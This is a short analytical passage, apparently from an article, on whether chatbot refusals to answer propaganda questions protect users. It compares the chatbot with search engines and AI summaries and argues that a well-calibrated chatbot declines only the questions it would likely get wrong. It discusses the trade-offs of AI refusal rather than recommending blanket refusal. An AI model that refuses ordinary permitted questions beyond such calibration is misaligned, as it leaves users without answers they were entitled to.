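Whether a refusal protects users depends on what they do next. On the propaganda questions, users who switched from a chatbot to a search engine would, on average, have been more likely to find only the false story, and those who read the AI summary at the top of the page would have done even worse. But those averages cover every question in the test. A well-calibrated chatbot would decline only the questions it was most likely to get wrong, and a search might well do better than the chatbot on those.
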